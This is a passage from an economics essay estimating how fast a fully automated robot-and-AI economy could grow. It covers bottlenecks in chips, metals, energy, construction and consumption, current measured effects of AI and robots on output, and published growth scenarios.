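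If the number of robots takes a year to double at first, it grows a hundredfold in 6.6 years at a constant growth rate. If the growth rate doubles each time the number of robots has doubled three times, the expansion takes 4.7 years. It takes about two years if the growth rate doubles after every doubling in the number of robots, and 5.8 years if it doubles after every five. These estimates assume that factories, mines and power plants become cheaper as quickly as robots do. Davidson and Hadshar warn that any kind of capital whose cost falls more slowly as more of it is produced could hold back the rest.

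They think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. The comparison shows that complex things can reproduce quickly, but unlike animals, automated industry would have to build chip factories to copy itself.

### The dispute over semiconductors

Chips are the most disputed part of these calculations, because robots and AI workers need them and few things are harder to make. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a post on LessWrong, puts ASML's output at about 65 machines a year, with delivery times of 12 to 18 months. The post argues that AI could do the engineering and train technicians much faster, but that without humanoid robots, making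 the equipment would still limit growth. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, interviewed on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, also expects ASML to be the main constraint on AI computing by 2030.

Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (2025), find that a shortage of skilled people will limit chip manufacturing over the next decade, although a significant expansion is still plausible. This shortage affects how soon AI could automate the economy, but it would not limit production in the same way once machines could do the skilled work.

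Money is less likely to be the obstacle. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, estimates that Nvidia would earn about $200 billion in 2025 from chips that used up only about $6 billion of investment by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. The chip industry could therefore afford to spend several times as much on factories, though extra spending might not shorten delivery times. Growing at Binder's rate of 0.56 a year would require ASML to go from 65 machines a year to about 350 within three years, unless chipmakers got more out of each machine.

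When a reader raised the chip problem, Binder (djbinder on LessWrong) replied that the maximum rate describes an economy already organised for fast growth. Such an economy could make up for long delivery times with a larger chip industry, and chips would be only a small part of its capital. That answers the objection for the long run but not for the first few years, when the chip industry would still be its present size.

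Binder also conceded that the tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. This is a real possibility because the capital data cover only about 70 broad industries, and the calculation assigns each of the 398 detailed industries the average for its group. It therefore assumes that a chip plant needs no more capital per dollar of output than the rest of the electronics industry.

The amount of computing each AI worker needs may matter even more. In the central estimate, one server replaces more than 100 workers. Binder accepts that growth could be much slower if AI workers needed 1,000 times as much computing, but expects the cost of running AI to keep falling.

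## How long the build-up would take and what could slow it

Binder's maximum growth rates are for an economy that reinvests everything, opens each new factory without delay and never runs low on ore or oil. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder removes these assumptions one at a time. The table starts from an automated economy that pays for its own robots and computing. The growth rates are continuously compounded, and the last two columns are for plants running around the clock.

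| What the calculation includes | Rate at current plant use | Rate round the clock | Doubling time | Time to a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 10.5 months | 5.8 years |
| Also costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 12 months | 6.6 years |
| Also construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 14 months | 7.8 years |
| Also consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 26 months | 14 years |

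### Ore, oil and electricity

Mining companies work the best deposits first, so later deposits need more machinery for each tonne. Binder allows for this by doubling the capital that mines and wells need per unit of output, which lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.70. Most of the fall comes from oil and gas. Realistic increases in the capital needed for metals and other minerals would lower the rate by only about 0.02, because mining is a small part of the economy.

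Copper has the tightest supply of the common metals. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines means mining about as much again. Today's ore is about 0.5 per cent copper. In an economy ten times as large, miners would work ore of about 0.15 per cent and need 3.3 times as much capital per tonne of copper. Below about 0.1 per cent, the copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock minerals, and getting them out could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

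Binder's estimates for metals only go up to a tenfold expansion. A hundredfold rise in the stock of copper would take about 79 billion tonnes, and geologists estimate the world's total resources at 5 to 6 billion. The economy would therefore have to switch mostly to aluminium, which is far more abundant. An aluminium cable has to be thicker than a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Iron is less of a problem. If ore output grew in step with an economy that doubled every 20 months, miners would dig up about 600 billion tonnes by the time the economy had grown a hundredfold, and known resources exceed 800 billion.

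Oil would run short much sooner. Producers have extracted about 1.57 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that a third of past use, some 500 billion barrels, went into making the capital that exists today. Quadrupling the economy would require adding three times today's capital, which would take all the remaining oil. Once Binder includes other uses along the way, such as transport and plastics, the limit is closer to a doubling. Natural gas would become scarce after an eightfold to tenfold expansion. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

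The alternative is to run everything on electricity. Binder's maximum rate then falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power, or to 0.45 with solar farms and four hours of battery storage at the costs expected for 2030. Ignoring delays and consumption, these economies would still double in 17 to 18 months. A reliable solar grid would cost more, however, because four hours of storage would not last through a night. Binder intends the doubled cost of mining and energy to cover the move away from fossil fuels as well, but this appears too small, since solar power lowers the rate by almost four times as much as the doubling does.

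### Waiting for factories

Steel in a half-built factory produces nothing. This hardly matters at today's growth rates, but an economy that doubles in a year loses a lot of output to construction delays. If the economy grows at a rate g and a piece of capital starts work after a delay of T years, its effective cost is multiplied by e^(gT). Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, these delays make equipment about 5 per cent more expensive and buildings about 34 per cent more expensive.

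Builders use materials gradually, so an average delay of six months corresponds to about a year of construction. That is realistic for China but optimistic elsewhere. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) found that new factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China, six to nine at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. If buildings took two years everywhere, the growth rate would fall by about another 0.07, by Binder's figures. Machines that worked day and night might build faster, and Binder thinks three to six months is possible.

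### How much people would consume

The largest deduction is for consumption. Binder takes it from a standard model of saving, in which people weigh consumption now against more consumption later:

g = (m − ρ) / η

Here m is the maximum growth rate and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, which should include the risk that a catastrophe stops them enjoying it. The parameter η describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar if η is one, and cuts it to a quarter if η is two. A high η makes people save less, because they expect to be much richer soon.

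With m at 0.59, ρ at 0.10 and η at 1.5, the formula gives growth of about 0.32 a year, Binder's final figure. At that rate, people reinvest a little over half of their net output. The result depends heavily on η and ρ. In a survey that Binder cites, economists chose an η of 1.35 on average, and their most common choice was one. With η at one and ρ at 0.02, growth would be 0.57 a year and the economy would double in 15 months. With η at two and ρ at 0.10, doubling would take almost three years.

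The same formula gives a rough figure for an economy that runs on solar power. If construction delays lower its growth rate by the same proportion as in the table, from 0.45 to 0.38, consumption then lowers it to about 0.19, and output doubles every 3.7 years. No large economy has grown that fast for long, but a hundredfold expansion would still take about 25 years.

### Changing what industry makes

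All these rates apply to an economy that already produces the right mix of goods, which today's does not, so Binder also modelled how the United States could shift to that mix. The model divides the 2017 economy into 71 industries and assumes that machines can do every job from the first day. A computer then calculates which industries to expand at each moment while keeping consumption at or above its present level.

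Machinery and metals grow first, and their output doubles within months. Every other industry needs machines before it can expand, and those machines need metal. Both industries are also small today, so they can double by taking a small share of what the rest of the economy makes. Electricity is harder to expand because it is already a large industry, power stations need a lot of capital, and households use much of the supply.

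Binder treats energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size, because everything needs energy. The table shows how many years energy output would take to reach each multiple of its present level.

| Assumptions | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants at current use | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing at estimated cost, plants at current use | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
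| The same, with plants running round the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Round the clock, with half of output saved and half-year delays | 4.3 | 6.6 | – |

In the last case the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second only 2.3, because by then the economy has built up the industries it needs. If people saved only 30 per cent and delays lasted a year, the first doubling would take 6.7 years. Saving more than about 70 per cent would not help, because the machinery and power industries could not absorb the extra investment fast enough. Converting existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, since people still use most of them and much of the rest is housing.

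A real transition would probably be slower than the simulated one. Firms would not know in advance which industries' products were about to become scarce, and some would build the wrong things. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers. Factories might employ more people for a while. But an economy close to full automation would probably have already moved towards making robots and data centres, which would give it a head start.

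### Checking the number of robots

Binder's model has about 20 million robots by the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. Denain and Rivière separately estimated robot production from factories and parts. Manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Existing suppliers could support about 500,000 a year, because each robot needs several reducers, which are precision gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement.

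Denain and Rivière then asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, when they expect output to be about 200,000 robots a year. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable. If the supply of reducers grew 10 to 30 times, it could support 5 to 15 million, though the top of that range would require almost everything to go well. Making ten million a year would take factory space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas plants and 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers.

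If output rose smoothly from 200,000 to between 5 and 15 million a year over three years, then doubled in the fourth, manufacturers would make roughly 12 to 32 million robots in the four years. Binder's 20 million falls within this range. At the rates that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable, the total would be only 4 to 7 million, so the estimates agree only if there is an exceptional surge in demand. Without one, production could be far lower. Bank of America expects shipments of 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, according to Fortune (2026).

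Both estimates leave out factors that could speed up production. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories and that robots do not yet help to build more robots. Wheeled machines and robot arms, which are simpler to make than humanoids, could also do much of the work.

### An illustrative time to a hundredfold

A hundredfold expansion of energy output would take roughly 14 years after full automation. Output would double twice in the first 6.6 years if people save half of output and delays last half a year. The remaining 4.64 doublings would take another 7.7 years, using Binder's estimate that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months.

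The later doubling time has a large effect on the total:

| Case | First two doublings | Later doubling time | Time to a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything above present consumption reinvested, no delays | 3.8 years | 10.5 months | 8 years |
| Half reinvested | 6.6 years | 20 months | 14 years |
| All the deductions in the first table | 6.6 years | 26 months | 17 years |
| Solar power, with delays and consumption | 6.6 years | 3.7 years | 24 years |

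The 20-month figure is probably too short for a case with construction delays, since halving the maximum rate before any deductions gives about the same figure. Seventeen years is more consistent with Binder's other assumptions. The solar row uses the rough estimate above and keeps the faster start, although an economy switching to solar power from the beginning would start more slowly.

None of these totals includes the years needed to reach full automation, which could be the longest part of the wait. They use US data and measure physical output, so world GDP could grow much less. They also leave out new technology, which would shorten the build-up, and the redesigned production methods that raise Binder's maximum rate to between 1 and 2. Wars, chip shortages and laws against automated factories would lengthen the build-up.

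### Who would want a hundred times as much?

Factories can build more factories without consumers, but their owners need a reason to keep building. For the first few doublings of output, that reason is unmet demand. Most people are poor by American standards, and Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase takes a little over three doublings, half as many as a hundredfold increase.

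The build-up could slow if demand for manufactured goods levelled off, because new factories would earn less and investors would build fewer of them. A household with two refrigerators has little use for a third, and people who get richer tend to spend more on holidays, medical care and things made by hand. But demand for some things may never level off. People might always pay for better health, and robots could run the laboratories that look for treatments. Countries could also want ever more weapons as long as their rivals kept building them.

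People might also choose more leisure, as they have before when they became richer. This would reduce output only while some essential work still needed people. If everyone halved their hours and nothing could substitute for the tasks people did, output would be half of what it could have been. Under full automation, people's choices would affect growth only through how much owners reinvested instead of spending.

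Owners have a reason to delay consumption. In Binder's transition model, within a few years people who save 60 to 80 per cent of output both produce and consume more than people who save much less, and by the eighth year they consume far more. Even if 80 per cent of output went to consumption, energy production would still double in under six years, ignoring construction delays.

### Refusal, delay and damage

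Governments could ban or restrict automated factories. Binder accepts that regulation would slow growth but doubts that it could stop growth altogether, because the factories could operate almost anywhere and the profits would be enormous. If one American state refused them, investors would build in another, and if the United States refused, China could soon have a much larger industrial base.

That argument is weaker for the parts of the supply chain that only a few firms can make. A country with iron and sunlight may still be unable to make advanced chips without ASML's lithography machines. A few governments could restrict access to those machines, at least until other countries learned to build them. Restraint would then require agreement among only a few countries, though each would still be tempted to break it.

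Countries with a small share of world output could raise it a hundredfold on their own. If countries with a tenth of world output grew at a continuous rate of 0.32 a year and the rest did not grow at all, world output would take about 21.6 years to rise a hundredfold, compared with 14.4 if every country grew at that rate. This assumes that the growing countries could buy or find enough raw materials for economies about 1,000 times their starting size, which would be much harder than finding enough to grow a hundredfold.

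Slow adoption has a similar effect. Suppose investors divert a share f of GDP each year into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at a rate m. If capital in this sector is worth k years of output, it matches the size of the original economy after:

T = ln(1 + m·k/f) / m

With m at 0.6 and k at three, this takes 4.5 years if f is 13 per cent, roughly the share the United States now invests in buildings, equipment and housing. If f is 0.1 per cent, it takes 12.5 years. Cutting the investment 130-fold adds only eight years, because the automated sector soon grows mainly by reinvesting its own output. The calculation assumes robots that can already do all the work, which present robots cannot. Interact Analysis, a market research firm, found that humanoid deployments in 2025 were mostly small trials that depended on subsidies, strategic investors and suppliers.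 Their slow spread is weak evidence of how firms would respond to a robot that paid for itself in weeks.

Damage to the environment could give people a stronger reason to refuse. At a hundred times present energy use, even the efficient thin-film solar panels that Binder designed for fast reproduction would cover about 30 per cent of the world's land. Nuclear power would need much less land, but using it to raise energy use a hundredfold from today's 18 terawatts would release about 3.5 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, nearly as much as the extra heat that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would trap. Solar panels would add far less heat, since the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

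People may also become less willing to accept such damage as they get richer. The 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* discusses the objection that demand for safety and security would rise. This effect could be strong, because in the saving model with η at two, going from ten to 100 times today's consumption is worth only a tenth as much as going from today's level to ten times it. People who would accept great disruption to escape poverty might not accept it to get richer once they are rich.

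### Whether competition would force growth

Binder answers many of these objections by arguing that competition would force countries to keep reinvesting. Imagine two countries of equal size that could each grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first has 2.2 times the output of the second after two years, and 7.4 times after five. Military power depends on industrial output, so the slower country would have to catch up or risk domination.

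Competition between firms would raise saving less than this suggests. A firm that reinvests all its profits may take customers from one that doesn't, but its shareholders can still sell some shares each year and spend the money, and a country's saving depends on what all its owners spend. The mix of owners would change, however. With a return of 59 per cent a year, the wealth of owners who saved 80 per cent of their returns would double about every three years relative to the wealth of those who saved 40 per cent. Within a decade or so, the biggest savers would own most of the capital, and the average saving rate would rise towards theirs.

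States can act faster, because they can tax and invest directly. Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discuss in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage. Such governments could hold down consumption and override local objections to mines and power plants. A military threat can also redirect industry quickly. Denain and Rivière calculate that American output of fighter planes rose 2.8-fold a year once the Second World War had raised demand. But an arms race also diverts output to weapons, which cannot make more machines.

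Wartime production also fell sharply as soon as the demand ended, and pressure to reinvest would probably last only as long as the rivalry did. A country with a quarter of world output that grew at 0.32 a year, while everyone else grew at 3 per cent, would produce more than the rest of the world combined in just under four years. By then its output would have risen only about 3.4-fold. If no rival could catch up, its people could decide to consume more and accept slower growth. Competition could force output up a hundredfold only if several powers stayed closely matched for a decade or more, without a war or an agreement to stop.

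## What AI and robots have added to output so far

No national economy has yet grown at anywhere near the rates Binder calculates for automated industry. US GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Commerce Department's first estimate (Associated Press, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, Boston 25 News, 2026). First estimates can be far off. For example, the department later raised its initial second-quarter figure from 1.5 per cent to 2.2 per cent (Financial Express, *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate*, 2026).

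Output per hour worked is a better measure of AI's effects. In US businesses outside farming it rose by 2.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). (The 3.6 per cent in the title is the quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate.) Productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019. AI is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because almost half of the period since 2019 came before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Productivity growth has also not sped up as more people have started using AI. It was 3.2 per cent in 2024 and 2.3 per cent in 2025, according to official figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026).

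### Building data centres

Spending on data centres adds to GDP when a firm installs the equipment, whether or not the equipment proves useful. Investment in information-processing equipment, which includes servers and AI chips, rose at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent in the third quarter, and investment in software rose at 9.6 per cent. The official accounts do not separate AI from other computing, so any estimate of its contribution is rough. An item's contribution to GDP growth is its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. If information-processing equipment makes up 2 per cent of GDP, it contributed about 0.75 percentage points of the 3.4 per cent growth in GDP.

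But much of this equipment comes from abroad, and statisticians subtract imports because GDP counts only domestic production. If three quarters of the extra equipment was foreign, the net contribution was only about 0.2 points. In the second quarter, consumer spending, investment and exports together added about 3.8 points, but GDP grew by only 2.2 per cent. Imports accounted for most of the difference, though AI equipment was only part of them.

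An imported server has no net effect on American GDP, because it is counted as investment and then subtracted as an import, but it adds to the GDP of the country that made it. US GDP figures therefore understate what building data centres adds to world output.

Michael Pearce of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics attributes third-quarter US growth partly to the AI boom and expects growth to depend increasingly on capital spending, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026). Investment adds directly to growth only while it is rising, so if firms spent the same record amount on data centres every year, the direct contribution would fall to zero.

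### Using AI at work

A law firm's payment for an AI service is not final output, because the service is an input to the firm's work, like the flour in a loaf. The service raises GDP only if the lawyers do more or better work with it. If they finish early and spend the time saved on something unproductive, GDP does not rise.

Surveys measure how much time workers think AI saves them. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in summer 2026. A third of workers used AI at least once a month and said it saved them an hour or more a week. Nine per cent said it saved them eight hours or more, and they accounted for over half of all the reported hours saved.

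These figures imply an average saving of at least one hour a week across all workers. If the heaviest users save 12 hours on average, the average across all workers could be about two hours. In a 37-hour week, saving one to two hours would raise output per hour by 3 to 6 per cent, provided people used the time for equally valuable work. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, that gain would add 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

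The official data make such a large gain unlikely. Productivity is growing only about 0.6 percentage points a year faster than it did between 2007 and 2019, and part of that must come from the extra equipment. Unless other sources of growth have weakened, using AI has probably added no more than a few tenths of a point to annual growth.

Workers spend some of the time AI saves them correcting its work. The Work AI Institute, which the AI company Glean sponsors, surveyed 6,000 people who work with digital tools in the United States, Britain and Australia. They said AI saved them about 11 hours a week, but they spent more than six hours checking its output, fixing mistakes and trying again (Los Angeles Times, *AI is cutting hours of office work*, 2026). Three quarters said they were more productive, but only 13 per cent of the organisations had seen significant business gains.

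Both surveys record what people believe, and neither compares those people with similar workers who had no AI. The number of users is also uncertain. Lazer and colleagues found that 45 per cent of workers use AI for their jobs at least monthly, while Census Bureau data in CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* put the share who use it on the job at about 55 per cent.

### Why gains can arrive late

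Firms often have to reorganise before a new technology raises productivity, as American factories did with electric motors. CBS News reports research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology which found that AI at first lowered productivity in manufacturing firms and raised it only later. Economists call this pattern a J-curve.

Suppose a firm moves ten of its 100 employees from their usual jobs to redesigning its work around AI. Sales fall by 10 per cent while hours stay the same, so measured productivity also falls by 10 per cent. If the new methods make everyone 20 per cent more productive and the ten people then return to their old jobs, measured productivity rises by a third, from 90 per cent of its original level to 120 per cent. Statisticians do not count most reorganisation as investment, so they understate growth during the redesign and overstate it afterwards.

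National figures combine firms at every stage of this process, so productivity dips at some firms hide gains at others. A J-curve can therefore explain why widespread use of AI has not yet clearly raised productivity. But productivity would look the same if AI were less useful than its users believe, and only later data can separate the two explanations.

### Robots in factories

Industrial robots are spreading faster than the economy is growing, but far more slowly than AI. The International Federation of Robotics counted 5 million in use in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). Factories installed 603,000 that year, up 11 per cent (DCNews, *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*). Since the stock rose by only about 420,000, some 180,000 of the new robots in effect replaced old ones.

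The stock of robots has more than doubled in seven years. At 9 per cent growth a year, it would double in eight years and grow a hundredfold in 53. The International Federation of Robotics forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, which implies that yearly installations would grow by about 7 per cent a year from 2026.

China accounted for all of the increase in robot installations in 2025. Its factories installed 354,000 robots, 20 per cent more than the year before, while the rest of the world installed about 250,000 in each year. Installations rose by 12 per cent in the United States but fell by 19 per cent in Japan and 8 per cent in Germany.

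Humanoid robots are much rarer, and counts vary. In the first half of 2026, the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 shipments worldwide, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese manufacturers alone shipped over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 for the whole year and Counterpoint more than 50,000, both well below Bank of America's forecast of 90,000.

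It is also unclear how much work these machines do. Smart Analytics Global classifies more than 70 per cent of shipments as industrial or commercial. Counterpoint expects service and industrial uses to overtake entertainment, research and training-data collection only over the next five years. The IFR counted 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, and buyers wanted many of them to generate AI training data. Carmakers testing humanoids typically use fewer than ten.

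Even if all 60,000 humanoids expected in 2026 cost $100,000 each, their total value would be $6 billion, or about 0.005 per cent of world output. Their number could grow severalfold every year for some time before they noticeably affected GDP.

### A sector already growing explosively

AI computing has been growing far faster than the 30 per cent a year that defines explosive growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The total computing power of the world's AI chips tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew even faster, 4.6-fold in a year, because newer chips run them more efficiently.

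| Quantity | Latest yearly growth | Doubling time at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| US output per hour | 2.1% | 33 years |
| Industrial robots in use | 9% | 8 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 150% | 9 months |
| Humanoid robots shipped (Smart Analytics Global) | 275% | 6 months |

A small sector can grow at these rates for years without changing total growth much. If a sector that makes up 2 per cent of the economy grows by 37 per cent a year while everything else grows by 2.5 per cent, the whole economy grows by 3.2 per cent. If prices did not change, the sector would take 13 years to become as large as everything else. If its prices also fell by a fifth each year, spending on it would rise by only about 10 per cent a year, and catching up would take more than 50 years.

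AI computing also grows differently from the automated industry in Binder's calculations, because AI chips do not yet build chip factories or power stations. The sector grows because investors pay for it with money earned elsewhere, and because people and materials move into it from other industries. Its growth shows that investment can expand a complex industry 2.5-fold a year for several years, but not that it could keep up this pace without outside support.

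### AI in research

AI adds little to output now, but it could raise growth later if it makes researchers more productive. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, found that scientists save an average of nearly seven hours a week by using AI and put most of that time back into research. For a scientist who works 45 hours a week, this is equivalent to 18 per cent more research effort. Under the idea production function, with Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, that increase raises TFP growth from 1.3 to about 1.5 per cent a year at first. The effect then fades, and technology ends up about 6 per cent higher than it would have been.

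That calculation is generous, because it assumes that extra time at a desk is as useful as extra time in a laboratory. Of the 637 scientists the study surveyed, 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that about 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages such as physical experiments. Nearly half of those who saved time said they spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have overrepresented frequent users of AI.

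AI is further ahead in AI research, where most work happens on a computer and there are fewer physical bottlenecks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development its model Claude does. On this index, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas Anthropic measured. The company built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used AI to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes that there is no standard method for doing this.

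The share of work that AI leads is not a measure of how much faster research goes. METR (2026) published a formula for estimating the speed-up from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce:

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here U is a researcher's output as a multiple of its level before AI, g is how many times faster AI makes coding, β is the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. METR used an eightfold rise in code output. If β is 30 per cent and σ is 0.5, that rise implies that coding is 36 times as fast but that researchers get only 1.8 times as much done. Even instant coding would only about double researchers' output, because other work would be no faster. With σ at 2, U is 1.9, so it hardly depends on the elasticity. It depends much more on β, and rises to 2.7 if β is 50 per cent and σ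 is 0.5.

These results assume that the extra code is as useful as the old code. Anthropic said in August that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This is partly because people still review the code, which The Decoder reports has become the bottleneck. Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic let METR publish the main conclusions about risk from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors.

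### Signs of a faster pace

Binder and Jones disagree about how soon full automation could arrive, but both would expect growth near 3 per cent while people still do essential work in every industry. Present growth is therefore weak evidence of how fast a fully automated economy would grow.

The early growth of a fully automated sector would also be hard to see in GDP. Suppose the sector starts at 0.1 per cent of world output and grows at a continuous rate of 0.6 a year, close to Binder's rate for plants running at their present intensity. In its first year it adds less than 0.1 points to world growth, well below the usual revisions to the data. After five years it is about 2 per cent of world output and adds about 1.6 points a year.

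Counts of machines would show the change sooner. In Binder's model of the transition, machinery and metals double within months, well before total output does. There is no sign of this yet in the United States, where manufacturing output rose at an annual rate of 1.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. A robot stock that doubled every year or two instead of every eight would be another early sign, especially if the robots were working in mines, on building sites and in factories that make robots.

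Nordhaus's warning signs include a rising share of income for capital, and one measure has moved that way. Labour's share of output in US businesses fell to 53 per cent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth takes off when labour's share has fallen to about 20 per cent. The share can also fall for reasons unrelated to automation, such as higher profit margins. Several years of productivity growth well above its recent range of 2 to 3 per cent would be a more convincing sign.

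In research, a shrinking backlog of untested ideas would mean that machines had begun to speed up experiments, not just the work scientists do on computers.

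## Growth rates in published scenarios and expert surveys

Published estimates of AI's effect on growth run from an extra 0.07 percentage points a year to growth of 20 per cent a year or more. The estimates differ mainly because forecasters make different assumptions about how much work AI will do and whether that includes physical work.

### Adding up the tasks

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It uses a short formula:

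TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI makes a tenth of an economy's work 20 per cent cheaper, total costs fall by 2 per cent, and the same inputs produce about 2 per cent more.

Acemoglu estimated that AI could help with about a fifth of tasks, weighted by value, and that within ten years it would pay to use AI for a little under a quarter of those, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Early trials of AI assistants suggested a saving of about 27 per cent in labour costs. Labour made up a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the total saving on them was about 15 per cent. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 15 per cent gives a productivity gain of 0.7 per cent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

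The formula can also give large numbers. If AI halved the cost of half of all tasks, TFP would rise by about 25 per cent over the decade, or 2.3 per cent a year. Acemoglu's result is low because his inputs are based on roughly what AI could do in 2023. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) criticises low estimates in general for the same reason, because they cover models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 but not their successors. Acemoglu's figure is now mostly of historical interest, as an estimate of what those early models would add.

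Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied in 2024 with larger inputs and a central estimate of about 0.7 points a year, ten times Acemoglu's. An AI that cut costs by 23 per cent on 30 per cent of tasks would produce a gain of that size. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, give the range of Aghion and Bunel's estimates as 0.5 to 1.3 points and report that the two expect the gain to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

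Other estimates fall between the two. Economists at the OECD estimate that AI will raise annual TFP growth by 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points, and warned that sectors which make little use of AI could hold back the total gain. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects that AI will raise US GDP by only 1.5 per cent by 2035 and 3.7 per cent by 2075.

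All these calculations treat AI as a one-off change in costs. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that this leaves out slow changes in what people know. If people relied on AI instead of learning things themselves, some of the gain could later disappear.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues wrote their scenarios for Anthropic, which published them in September 2026. They use a similar formula, with labour's share of income (60 per cent) as an extra factor:

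TFP gain ≈ labour's share × share of labour tasks AI can affect × share of those done with AI × gain per task

The gain per task is in logarithms, so a gain of 0.80 multiplies productivity by 2.2. In the extreme scenario the formula gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.144, close to the full model's 13.4 per cent. In the modest scenario it gives 0.7 per cent, the same as Acemoglu's total for a decade.

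| US economy in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP above the path without AI | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year (continuous rate) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

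GDP rises by more than TFP because firms invest in more machines. In the extreme scenario the capital stock is 56 per cent larger than it would have been without AI. This increase is uncertain because it depends on how much more capital investors supply when returns rise. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 per cent rise in the return on capital increases its supply by 3 per cent. If supply rose by only 1 per cent, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21 per cent above the path without AI. If investors supplied any amount at the usual return, GDP would be 43 per cent above that path.

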